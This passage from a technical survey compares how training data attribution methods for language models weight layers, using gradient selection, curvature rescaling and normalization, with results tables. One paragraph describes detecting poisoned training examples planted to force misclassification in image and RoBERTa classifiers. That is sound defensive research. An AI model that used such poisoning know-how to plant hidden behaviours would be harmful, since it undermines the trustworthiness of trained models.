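The chosen blocks were in the middle for all five target tasks: 12 to 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and 18 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Gu and colleagues then measured how much the selected training sets overlapped across the five wordings, as the number of shared examples divided by the number in either set. They compared their method with TracIn and with LESS, a widely used method that selects data by gradient similarity over all layers. To separate the effect of the chosen block from that of a text-similarity ranking that the full method adds, they also tested the block alone. The table shows the average overlap and the average benchmark score after fine-tuning on the selected data, both in percent:

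| Method | Overlap, LLaMA | Overlap, Qwen | Benchmarks, LLaMA | Benchmarks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | – | 45.7 | 72.4 |
| TracIn, all layers | 49.1 | 35.7 | 46.2 | 72.2 |
| LESS, all layers | 48.2 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 73.0 |
| Chosen block alone | 56.4 | 47.0 | 47.2 | 73.3 |
| Chosen block and text similarity | 58.3 | 48.7 | 47.8 | 73.4 |

Without text similarity, the method still achieved about 80% of the gain in overlap. For Qwen on the multilingual question-answering task, however, overlap was lower with the full method (50.0%) than with LESS (62.8%).

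These results don't show that the middle is the most stable place to take gradients. Gu and colleagues appear to have used the same five wordings to choose the block and to test it, which favors their method. They also took gradients from one checkpoint for their method and from four for LESS and TracIn, so the methods differ in more than the number of layers. They don't report the overlap for any other single block, so we can't tell whether the block's position matters or whether using just one block is enough.

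Adding more blocks made little difference. Averaging the similarities from the five highest-scoring blocks raised the benchmark average by 0.19 points on LLaMA and 0.22 on Qwen. The best evidence on position comes from an experiment on LLaMA with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Gu and colleagues selected data using every third block, one at a time, and retrained the model after each selection. Performance was best with the middle blocks, and the block score peaked near block 15. This experiment compares blocks directly, but it covers only one model and one task.

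### Output-layer gradients do about as well

The gradient of the output matrix, like that of a middle block, can replace gradients from all layers and takes less computation. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) kept the selection rule of LESS but used only this gradient. It tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA-2-7B, on five tasks and three sizes of training set. The benchmark scores differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average, in either direction, and from those of random selection by 2.6. LESS used adapted LoRA gradients from four checkpoints, while the new method used the original model, so this comparison also involves differences other than the choice of layers.

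The two methods reached similar scores with very different data. When each selected 5,000 of about 197,000 examples for LLaMA, the two sets shared about 360 examples on average, or 3.7% of the examples chosen by either method. Two random selections would share about 130. Zhang and colleagues explain the similar scores by comparing the full gradients of batches of 128 examples. After subtracting the gradient of an average batch, they found a median cosine of 0.29 between batches chosen by the two methods, compared with 0.53 between two LESS batches and about zero between a LESS batch and a random one.

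Benchmark scores after data selection are a weak test of which layer gives the best attribution, because two rankings can differ on nearly every individual example and still select data that trains the model in a similar direction. The 0.8-point lead of Gu and colleagues' chosen block over LESS on LLaMA is therefore weak evidence that the block gives better attribution.

### Do middle layers hold more abstract content?

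Gu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for preferring the middle layers. They suggest that early layers mostly encode words and syntax, while late layers are closely tied to the output format and the choice of the next token, so gradients in the middle would reflect the task more than its wording. Vitel and Chhabra make a similar suggestion about the early and middle blocks of deeper models, and note that research on editing facts in language models also points to middle layers.

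*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports how accurately simple classifiers could predict the task's answer from each layer's activations after fine-tuning on noisy data. Except in sentiment analysis, accuracy was near zero in the first layers and higher in later ones. This fits the idea that early layers contain little information about the task, but it gives no reason to prefer the middle layers to the last ones.

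A layer's gradient depends on the error passed back from later layers as well as on its activations. As with word embeddings, that error can reflect the task even if an early block's activations don't. This could explain why gradients from the first quarter of Mistral's layers did so well at finding wrong labels.

Vitel and Chhabra analyze why middle layers work by comparing the average ranks of mislabeled and clean examples at each layer. The gap is widest where filtering works best, in the last blocks of RoBERTa and around blocks 15 to 20 of Qwen. This restates the result without explaining it, because a wide gap in ranks is what makes filtering work.

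Gu and colleagues have a measure that could test the explanation. It divides how much the updates vary between different examples by how much they vary between wordings of the same example, so a high value means content matters more than wording. They computed it only in the chosen block, to decide how much weight to give text similarity. Computing it in every block would show whether gradients in the middle blocks contain more content relative to wording.

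## The case for all layers, rescaled by curvature

The best block differs between models and between tests, so using a single block means searching for the right one. Curvature rescaling would make the search unnecessary. If some layers dominate a dot product only because their gradients are larger, putting all the gradients on the same scale should let every layer contribute.

### Two parameters on one scale

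The scale comes from the gradient covariance Σ, which is the average of g gᵀ over the training examples. (A true covariance would subtract the mean gradient first, but attribution methods usually skip this.) The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each parameter's gradient. For a model trained on log-probabilities, Σ is also a common approximation to the Hessian, so multiplying by its inverse gives an approximate influence function:

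score(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ g(z)

Suppose a model has two parameters with uncorrelated gradients, whose variances are 400 and 1. A typical gradient entry is then about 20 for the first parameter and 1 for the second.

| | Gradient | Raw dot product with query | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (20, 1) | – | – |
| Text A | (2, 3) | 43 | 3.1 |
| Text B | (6, −1) | 119 | −0.7 |

The raw dot product ranks B far above A because of the first parameter, even though B's entry there is less than a third of the typical size. The inverse covariance divides the first parameter's product by 400 and the second's by 1. Text A then scores 40/400 + 3 = 3.1, and text B scores 120/400 − 1 = −0.7, which makes it an opponent. Measuring every entry in standard deviations gives the same scores, because the query becomes (1, 1), A becomes (0.1, 3) and B becomes (0.3, −1).

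The inverse also corrects for overlap between parameters. If two parameters' gradients always rise and fall together, a raw dot product counts the same information twice.

### Noise and damping

Rescaling enlarges every direction with little variance, whether or not it contains useful information. Suppose the model has a third parameter whose gradient is only rounding error, with a variance of 0.0001. It contributes very little to the raw dot product, but after rescaling, its term is typically as large as the other two.

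Large models also have far more parameters than there are examples for estimating Σ. With a billion parameters and 100,000 examples, the gradients vary in at most 100,000 directions. The measured variance is zero in all other directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse.

The usual remedy for both problems is damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, show what this does to each direction. Compared with full rescaling, damping multiplies the term for a direction with variance v by

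v / (v + λ)

A direction keeps nearly all its weight if its variance is far above λ, and almost none if its variance is far below λ.

Damping can also bring back part of the imbalance that rescaling removed. A common setting for λ is a tenth of the average variance. For variances of 400 and 1, λ is about 20, and the factors are 0.95 and 0.05. The first parameter's typical term is then about 20 times as large as the second's. In the raw dot product it is 400 times as large, and under full rescaling the two are equal.

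How well a damped method balances the layers depends on whether each layer has its own λ. If it does, and the two parameters belong to different layers, their λs are 40 and 0.1, and both factors are 0.91. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set λ this way, at a tenth of the average for each layer.

Giving each layer its own λ helps balance the layers, but a layer with small, uninformative gradients then gets as much weight as one with small but useful gradients. Rescaling also removes the advantage of large gradients, but it can give large layers an advantage instead. Under full rescaling, an example's score with itself averages one unit per direction, so a layer with a million directions contributes 1,000 times as much to that score as a layer with 1,000.

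### How TRAK works

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats a trained network as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Statisticians have long had an accurate formula for how removing one example changes a logistic regression, and TRAK applies it to the network.

It starts by replacing the loss with a different output function,

f = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the correct label. A p of 0.9 gives 2.2, and 0.99 gives 4.6. In terms of f, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is exactly the loss of a logistic regression with output f. The formula also requires f to be linear in the parameters. TRAK therefore uses a first-order approximation around the trained weights, and the gradient of f takes the place of the regression's input. Park and colleagues prefer f to the loss because a linear approximation fits it better.

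The gradient covers the whole model, so TRAK shrinks it by random projection to a vector φ(z) of k numbers. TRAK used k = 4,000 for BERT and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The projection is itself a large computation. For a model with 300 million weights and k = 1,024, the random matrix would fill more than a terabyte, so the TRAK software generates its entries as needed and never stores them.

Random projection doesn't rebalance the layers, because it preserves dot products on average and so each layer keeps its share of the squared norm. It also adds random error in proportion to the length of the whole gradient, which can exceed the smaller layers' contribution. In the earlier example of three layers with norms of 1, 1 and 20, projecting to 4,000 numbers would add an error of about 6 to the dot product, while the two small layers together contribute only 1.2 to text A's score.

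Any rebalancing must therefore come from the next step, which multiplies by the inverse covariance of the projected gradients. If the rows of Φ are the projected gradients of all the training examples, the score from one model is

φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) · (1 − p)

Multiplying the gradient of f by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label of training example z, gives the gradient of the loss with the opposite sign.

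TRAK applies the inverse after the projection, so the inverse can't always separate a large layer from a small one. Suppose TRAK projected the two parameters with variances of 400 and 1 to a single number by adding them. The first parameter would account for 99.75% of that number's variance. The covariance would also be a single number, so dividing every score by it wouldn't change the ranking. With more projected dimensions, the inverse can shrink the large layer's strongest directions and leave others in which the small layer is detectable.

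Finally, TRAK uses several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. It averages the rescaled similarities and the 1 − p factors separately across these models, then multiplies the two averages. For tasks with more than two classes, it also sets small scores to zero.

### The linear datamodeling score

To evaluate TRAK, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method's scores predict the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five models on each half. For each test example and each half, they predicted the output by adding up the scores of the training examples in that half. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over test examples. It is 1 for a method that always puts the 100 halves in the right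 order, and about 0 for random scores.

The LDS depends on the scores of all the training examples, while the case deletion test depends only on those at the top of the ranking. The LDS requires 500 training runs, but the same 500 models can be used to evaluate every method.

| Data and model | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 0.203 | 0.056 | – |
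| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| QNLI, BERT-base | 0.416 | 0.077 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet | 0.188 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

On QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK averaged over ten models while the other two methods used one. On CIFAR-10, however, TRAK and TracIn both used 20 models, and TRAK's score was nearly five times as high as TracIn's. The influence function covered only the last layer because the calculation diverged or ran out of memory with more layers, so its low scores could come from the choice of layer, the approximation of the Hessian, or both.

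### Separating the layers from the inverse

Park and colleagues ran two ablations of TRAK that help separate these effects, changing one component at a time. In the first, they removed the inverse covariance but kept the gradients of all layers. On cats and dogs, the LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.056, no better than TracIn. In the second, they kept the inverse covariance but replaced the full gradient with the final activations, which they treat as equivalent to using only the last layer's gradient.

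| Data | Full gradient | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 0.516 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| QNLI | 0.589 | 0.195 |

This comparison is the best evidence that using all the layers helps, because both columns use curvature rescaling and average over 100 models. But the CIFAR-10 result may understate how well the last layer does, because with ten classes the last layer's gradient also depends on the class, which the activations alone don't capture.

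The ablations also suggest that the inverse matters more than the number of layers. On cats and dogs, the last layer with the inverse (0.198) did much better than all layers without it (0.056). A raw dot product over all layers is therefore a poor stand-in for TRAK, although both use the full gradient. Neither ablation tested the middle layers alone, so they could account for most of the gain from using all layers instead of just the last.

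Removing the factor 1 − p, which gives more weight to badly fitted training examples, lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.391. These examples take up many of the top places in last-layer rankings, but the drop in LDS shows that at least some of their extra weight is correct.

Averaging over models is a bigger practical obstacle. With one model, TRAK's LDS on cats and dogs was only 0.096, but training 100 copies of a large language model to explain its outputs is impractical. Checkpoints saved during fewer training runs can partly substitute for separately trained models. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

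### TRAK on facts

Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on Akyürek and colleagues' fact-tracing benchmark, using a 300-million-parameter version of mT5. TRAK scored 0.42, TracIn 0.09 and the keyword search BM25 0.77, where 1 means a true source always ranks first.

They then retrained the model without the sentences that each method had ranked highest for 50 facts. Accuracy on these facts was 100% with the full training set. It fell by 34 percentage points without TRAK's choices, 10 without BM25's, and 12 without all the sentences that the benchmark lists as true sources. The TRAK and BM25 removals each took out about 18,000 sentences, and the true-source removal took out 10,780.

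The model can evidently learn a fact without training on a sentence that states it. For example, it may combine two other facts, or pick up a pattern such as people from Bulgaria being Bulgarian. This weakens one of the main arguments for using the word embedding layer, that it did well on the same benchmark. That result depends on how highly the true sources ranked, and in Park and colleagues' experiment this ranking was a bad guide to the effect of retraining.

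### Kronecker-factored influence functions

TRAK makes the covariance manageable by first reducing the gradient's number of dimensions. Grosse and colleagues instead keep each layer's full gradient and approximate the layer's covariance with a method called EK-FAC.

Consider a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Its gradient has 16.8 million entries, so its covariance has 16.8 million squared, or about 280 trillion. For one token, the gradient is the outer product of the error d and the input a. If a and d vary independently, the covariance of the gradient splits into two small matrices, joined by a Kronecker product (⊗), which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other:

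Σ ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of a aᵀ and S is the average of d dᵀ

The two factors have 33.6 million entries together, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole. For two single tokens, the rescaled score is

(aᵀ A⁻¹ a′)(dᵀ S⁻¹ d′)

This is the product of input similarity and error agreement, with each rescaled separately. If all the inputs to a layer share a large component, A⁻¹ shrinks it, so two inputs count as similar only if they also share something less common.

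Inputs and errors aren't really independent, and the tokens of one text aren't independent of each other. EK-FAC partly corrects for this by keeping the directions that A and S define and measuring the variance along each of them again. *Usable XAI* (2024), which includes a small experiment with the method, writes the final score as a sum over layers:

score(z, z′) = Σₗ gₗ(z′)ᵀ (Σₗ + λₗ I)⁻¹ gₗ(z)

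Each layer has its own covariance Σₗ and damping λₗ, so no layer dominates just because its gradients are large. However, the method ignores correlations between layers.

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with 810 million parameters or more. They studied four models and compared EK-FAC's estimates with the effects of small adjustments to the trained model, because retraining such models is impractical. A high correlation in this test shows that the approximation is accurate, but not that it predicts the result of retraining from scratch, which the LDS measures.

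They restricted the calculation to the feed-forward layers, leaving out attention and the embedding and unembedding matrices. They also found that patterns of influence vary a lot with model size, and they question how far their conclusions apply to larger models. Conclusions about layers may not hold for larger models either.

### How LoGra shrinks the gradient

EK-FAC has to recompute the training gradients for every new batch of queries, because the full gradients are too large to store. Choe and colleagues estimate that scoring 256 queries against a billion tokens of text for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would take 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU. Their method, LoGra, computes projected gradients once and reuses them for all later queries, without ever forming the full gradients.

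LoGra projects the input a with a small random matrix Pᵢ and the error d with another, Pₒ. It then multiplies the two short vectors and adds up the results over the tokens t:

Pₒ G Pᵢᵀ = Σₜ (Pₒ dₜ)(Pᵢ aₜ)ᵀ

The result is the same as computing the full gradient G and then projecting it on both sides. For the matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, Choe and colleagues' setting for large models reduces a and d to 64 numbers each and the gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. These are the costs for one such matrix and a text of 1,000 tokens:

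| | Ordinary projection | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the projection matrices | 68.7 billion | 524,288 |
| Their size at two bytes per entry | 137 gigabytes | 1 megabyte |
| Multiplications for one text | 85 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Numbers stored for one text | 4,096 | 4,096 |

LoGra projects each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 dimensions, whatever the matrix's size. The covariance of the projected gradients then has only 16.8 million entries, so LoGra can invert it directly without assuming that inputs and errors are independent. Each matrix has its own covariance and damping, and using the same number of dimensions for every matrix prevents the largest ones from dominating after rescaling.

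Choe and colleagues regard projection as a cruder form of damping, because it drops some directions completely. They tried projecting onto the directions with the most variance instead of random ones. This improved results on two image benchmarks but not for GPT-2, where they suspect they estimated the best directions poorly. Park and colleagues had similarly found that TRAK's LDS on cats and dogs eventually fell as they added more projected dimensions. Both results fit the idea that low-variance directions are often mostly noise.

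### LoGra's accuracy and coverage

In retraining tests on two small image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than a plain gradient dot product. It also beat TRAK on the image tasks, though Choe and colleagues had no TRAK implementation for GPT-2. On the Llama model, LoGra scored about 79,000 pairs of texts per second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC, but it had to store 3.5 terabytes of projected gradients.

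The code for their experiments on models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters selects only the feed-forward linear layers, leaving out attention, the word embedding layer and the output matrix. Storage is a likely reason. A Llama block has three feed-forward matrices and four attention matrices, and LoGra stores the same number of values for each matrix, so adding attention would more than double the 3.5 terabytes.

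This choice conflicts with their account of earlier research. They criticize methods that use only the last few layers, citing Grosse and colleagues among others as evidence that a subset of layers can't capture the full influence of an example. Yet Grosse and colleagues used a subset too, and so did Choe and colleagues in their largest experiments. Feed-forward matrices from every block probably capture more of the influence than the last layer alone, but these experiments don't show how much those matrices miss.

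Rescaling also didn't stop a few training texts with very large gradients from appearing at the top of many rankings, so Choe and colleagues adjusted each text's score by its influence on itself. One strange stretch of output could still dominate a query. When the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model ended an answer about American healthcare with a garbled web address, the second and third most influential texts were long lists of image links.

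### TrackStar

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these corrections in a method called TrackStar and applies it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data.

TrackStar rescales the gradient twice. First, before projection, it divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of that parameter's average squared gradient, which the optimizer already tracks during training. Both gradients in the dot product are rescaled this way, so each term is divided by the parameter's variance, as in the two-parameter example. Rescaling before projection lets TrackStar correct individual parameters with unusually large gradients. TRAK can't do this because it rescales after projection has mixed the parameters together.

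However, the optimizer's average comes from batches of 1,024 texts rather than single texts. Batch gradients are longer in layers where gradients agree across texts, so TrackStar shrinks these layers' gradients more than their per-example lengths would justify.

TrackStar divides the model's 32 blocks into eight sets of four and separates attention from feed-forward matrices, which gives 16 groups. It projects each group to 4,096 numbers with the same two-sided method as LoGra, multiplies the result by the inverse square root of the group's covariance, and scales the combined vector to length 1. Full rescaling is itself a choice of layer weights, because it gives every group about the same average weight. Attention in the first four blocks, for example, counts about as much as the feed-forward parts of the last four.

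TrackStar also mixes in a covariance computed from the queries. Queries about birthplaces, for example, all share the wording "was born in the city of". The mixed covariance shrinks the directions that come from this template and leaves those that come from the particular person and city.

### What each correction adds

Chang and colleagues tested the corrections on 5,415 facts, searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each. They scored each method from 0 to 1, as in fact tracing with TRAK, by how highly it ranked a sentence that states the fact. Because retraining wasn't feasible, they also took one more training step on each of the top ten sentences and recorded the average change in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

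| Method | Ranking of true sources | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.064 | +0.35 |
| Scaled to length 1 | 0.266 | +0.65 |
| Length 1 and optimizer correction | 0.300 | +0.71 |
| Length 1 and inverse covariance | 0.290 | +0.85 |
| Length 1 and both corrections | 0.295 | +0.87 |
| TrackStar, with the mixed covariance | 0.365 | +0.90 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02 |

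Scaling gradients to length 1 improved the ranking far more than ordinary curvature rescaling did. Curvature mattered more for the change in probability, where rescaling by the inverse covariance raised the gain from 0.65 to 0.85. Using both kinds of rescaling did little better than using the inverse covariance alone, so their effects overlap.

The search over all the training passages showed even more clearly that rescaling parameters isn't enough. A dot product with the optimizer correction, but without scaling gradients to length 1, had a ranking score of 0.003 and raised the probability by only 0.04 points. Scaling gradients to length 1 increased these to 0.252 and 1.95, and the full method reached 0.338 and 2.11. Curvature rescaling puts parameters, but not examples, on a common scale, so long, irrelevant passages with large gradients often ranked highest when gradients weren't scaled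 to length 1.

TRAK failed in the large search mainly because it averages the factor 1 − p over a whole text instead of applying it to each token, and because it doesn't scale vectors to length 1. Its failure is therefore not strong evidence against using the full gradient. In a smaller search with 300 distractors per fact, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK scored 0.401, close to Park and colleagues' own result.

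### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the LDS of several methods on a fine-tuned language model with 500 million parameters. Averaged over four data sets, TracIn scored 0.113 and LoGra 0.185 when both stored 18,432 numbers per example. With only 1,152 numbers, LoGra's score fell to 0.138. LoGra's gain over TracIn is much smaller than TRAK's on images, and some of it may come from scaling to length 1, which the paper's version of LoGra also does.

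Their own method, AirRep, scored 0.262 without using any gradients. It is a small text encoder trained to predict which sets of examples lower a model's loss on a given test example. Training it took 10,000 short fine-tuning runs, but the trained encoder can also score new data sets. For someone who can do that many runs, the choice of layers may not matter.

Rescaling all the blocks isn't always best either. RISE, which uses only the output matrix, beat TrackStar in most of Ran and colleagues' tests, though the two methods differ in more than which layers they use.

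Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, wrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared the gradients in eight models. They left out both vocabulary-sized matrices so that shared answer words couldn't make two gradients similar. After correcting for noise, they found a cosine of about 0.4 between gradients from different benchmarks with similar answer formats, and about zero between gradients from the same questions in very different formats.

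The blocks' gradients therefore strongly reflect surface form even without the vocabulary matrices, which is evidence against the idea that middle layers mostly represent abstract content. However, Kim and colleagues didn't rescale by curvature. If the training data contained many formats, the directions that distinguish them should have high variance, and an inverse covariance would shrink the gradients along those directions. TrackStar's mixed covariance works on the same principle and improved its ranking of true sources, but the queries in that test all asked for short factual answers.

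### Do these methods use all the layers?

| Method | Parameters used | Scope of the inverse covariance |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | All | The whole projected gradient |
| EK-FAC, in Grosse and colleagues' study | Feed-forward parts | One layer |
| LoGra, in the experiments on large models | Feed-forward parts | One matrix |
| TrackStar | Attention and feed-forward parts | Attention or feed-forward parts of four blocks |

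Only TRAK uses all the layers. Chang and colleagues describe TrackStar as using every parameter except the word embedding layer, but their 16 groups contain only attention and feed-forward matrices, not a separate output matrix. The two descriptions agree if the model ties its input and output embeddings, because excluding the embedding table then also excludes the output matrix.

The three methods designed for large language models are therefore more accurately described as using all the blocks. They are at least as much evidence for using the middle layers as for using every layer, and they differ from Vitel and Chhabra and from Gu and colleagues mainly in not selecting particular blocks.

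Leaving out the vocabulary matrices is also a major choice of layers, because the output matrix's gradient is often large. If curvature rescaling works as intended, adding that matrix should do little harm and might help. Chang and colleagues' ablations varied the corrections and the number of projected dimensions but kept the same layers, so they don't test this prediction.

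## Normalizing, ranking or weighting each layer separately

Curvature rescaling requires estimating and inverting a large covariance matrix. Several methods that need less compute also include many layers in the score while keeping any one layer from dominating it. The simplest divides by the gradient's length. As the earlier three-layer example showed, dividing by the whole gradient's length removes only the advantage of training examples with large overall gradients, while dividing each layer's gradient by its own length also removes the advantage of layers with large gradients.

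### Training examples with large gradients

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, wanted to stop influence functions from returning the same few outliers for every prediction. Giving a training example z a little extra weight ε moves the parameters by about ε‖H⁻¹g(z)‖ and changes the test loss by about ε · IF(z, z′). If the parameters may move no further than δ, the largest possible change in test loss is

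δ · |IF(z, z′)| / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖

RelatIF ranks training examples by this ratio. For a given test example, this gives the same order as the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter change that each training example would cause. A second version limits the change in the model's losses instead, and divides each training example's influence by the square root of its influence on itself.

Barshan and colleagues collected the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Influence functions returned only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. RelatIF, which normalizes the influence score, returned about 26,430, with an average probability of 0.93. Barshan and colleagues still recommend the unnormalized score for debugging, because someone looking for bad data wants to see the outliers.

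Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared similarity scores on images, text and tables. They checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model predicted for the test example. In a harder test, they randomly merged the classes into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test example.

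| Score | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The dot product and the influence function often gave the highest scores to the same few training examples with extremely large gradients. If one example's gradient is 20 times as long as another's, a cosine just above 0.05 gives it a higher dot product than the other would get with a cosine of 1.

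These tests measure whether an explanation looks plausible, not whether removing the example would change the prediction. They also favor the cosine. Hanawa and colleagues show that in logistic regression, the cosine between two examples' errors is never negative if the examples have the same label, but can be negative if their labels differ. An example from another class can still be influential.

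In language models, a text's length also affects the size of its gradient. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over an answer's tokens. If the token gradients are the same size and perpendicular to one another, the average over 1,000 tokens is a tenth the size of the average over 10. Selecting data by dot product therefore strongly favored short answers and produced worse models, so *LESS* uses the cosine. Kim and colleagues say the purpose of the cosine is to stop long answers from dominating, which would be right for a loss summed over tokens but not for an average.

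Dividing by a text's total gradient length also can't correct an imbalance between tokens within the text. The usual loss gives a token a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a fact the model has learned well adds almost nothing to the text's gradient. In the made-up functions task of Yu and colleagues, both the dot product and the cosine found fewer than 35% of the documents that taught a function. In one setting with distractors, the dot product found 1%. Removing the factor 1 − p raised this to 35%, and also keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%.

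### Gradients that share a direction

Large gradients are only one reason that the same training examples rank highly for every query. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, using four music generators with 0.4 to 3.3 billion trainable parameters. They fine-tuned each on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored every segment against 480 generated pieces. They put each piece's scores on the same scale, then averaged each segment's scores over all the pieces. This average is the part of a segment's score that doesn't depend on the particular piece.

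With the dot product, these averages accounted for 11% to 40% of the variance in the scores, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. The cosine gave almost the same figures. For the dot product, the rank correlation between a segment's average score and its gradient length was between −0.06 and 0.15, so length explained very little.

The generated pieces' gradients shared a direction, and segments aligned with it scored highly for every piece. The shared direction was weak, since the reported figures imply an average cosine of only about 0.04 to 0.08 between two pieces' gradients. Curvature rescaling reduced the shared direction's effect, and with TRAK the averages accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variance.

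Han and colleagues warn that the dot product and cosine scores correlate with alignment by definition, and they treat the weak correlation with length as more informative. However, all their segments last ten seconds, which removes one of the main reasons gradient lengths differ between texts. The study therefore shows that dividing by length isn't always enough, but it doesn't show that length is unimportant in language models.

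They also fine-tuned the models again without the 10% of segments that had the highest averages. In all four models, this lowered the likelihood of the generated pieces more than removing random segments did. Training examples that rank highly for every query can therefore affect every output, even though they don't explain why one output differs from another.

### Dividing by each layer's length

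In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) used both kinds of normalization to find poisoned training data. In a simple test, they added 150 images of the digit zero, labeled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The model learned to classify every zero as an airplane. But TracIn and influence functions often ranked the zeros below ordinary photographs, because the model fitted the zeros so well that their losses and gradients were tiny.

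Their remedy is to replace the dot product at each TracIn checkpoint with a cosine, either over the whole gradient (GAS) or in each layer separately (GAS-L). Leaving out a constant for the batch size,

GAS(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(g(z), g(z′))

GAS-L(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ Σₗ cos(gₗ(z), gₗ(z′))

with all the gradients taken at checkpoint i. Dividing by the test example's length would not change the ranking at a single checkpoint. Over several checkpoints, it stops those where the test gradient is large from dominating the sum.

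The per-layer version followed measurements of gradients in a small image classifier. The first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but more than half of the gradient norm, so an average parameter in these layers contributed over 2,000 times as much to the norm as one elsewhere. Which of the two layers had the larger gradient depended on the type of attack, so no fixed choice of layer would have solved the problem.

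Normalizing either way improved results a lot. In a text classifier based on RoBERTa, both versions found almost all of the 50 poisoned sentences among about 67,000 clean ones, while the original methods did poorly. The two versions differed less from each other. Over four attacks, each did best once, and they were about equal on the other two. When Hammoudeh and Lowd removed influential clean images and retrained, normalizing by layer did best except when they removed a large share of the data.

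Normalizing by layer helped influence functions more. It improved a measure of how highly the poisoned examples ranked by up to 3.5 times compared with normalizing the whole gradient. The way influence functions approximate the inverse Hessian can make some layers' values very large, and dividing by the whole gradient's length leaves that imbalance in place.

Even when every layer's gradient is scaled to the same length, layers whose cosines differ more between training examples have more effect on the ranking. This can favor small layers. Two random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a set of 100 biases and 0.0002 for a matrix with 16.8 million weights. Real gradients aren't random, so the gap should be narrower, but chance similarity in a tiny layer could still outweigh a real match in a large one.

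Ran and colleagues measured the variance of per-layer cosines between the gradients of 1,000 single tokens in Pythia and OLMo models. The variance fell through the middle layers and rose again near the last layer. So even when each layer is scored by cosine, the middle layers could affect the ranking less than the layers at either end.

### Adam's rescaling in LESS

LESS changes the balance between layers in a different way, by replacing the training example's gradient with the step that the Adam optimizer would take on it. Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, for every parameter. The step is proportional to

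Γ(z) = m / √(v + ε)

after adding the gradient of z to both averages, where ε is a tiny constant. The score is then

LESS(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(g(z′), Γ(z))

Adam's division by √v puts every parameter's step on about the same scale. If one layer's gradients are typically 20 times as large as another's, Adam divides them by a number about 20 times as large. Scaling each parameter separately therefore also changes the balance between layers.

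However, LESS rescales only the candidate's gradient, using an Adam step, and leaves the query's gradient as it is. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the method in the same way. If the two layers have the same number of parameters and the same cosines, the layer with the larger gradients has 400 times the weight of the other in a raw dot product and about 20 times in LESS. The cosine in LESS doesn't reduce this imbalance, because it divides the whole vector by its length. TrackStar rescales both gradients, which makes the weights about equal.

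Adam's running average, m, also adds a part to the score that doesn't come from the candidate. With the usual settings, the candidate's own gradient has a weight of only a tenth in m, and the rest of m is the same for every candidate. This shared part adds nearly the same amount to every dot product, but dividing by the length of Γ(z) makes that amount differ between candidates, so it can affect the ranking.

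The choice of scaling affects which training examples a user sees. Schoenegger and Roth compared raw gradients, gradients scaled to length 1, Adam-adjusted gradients and Hessian-adjusted gradients in seven LoRA-tuned language models. The four methods gave largely similar results for which training documents resemble each other, but only moderately similar rankings of the documents for a given test example.

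### Rank and Vote

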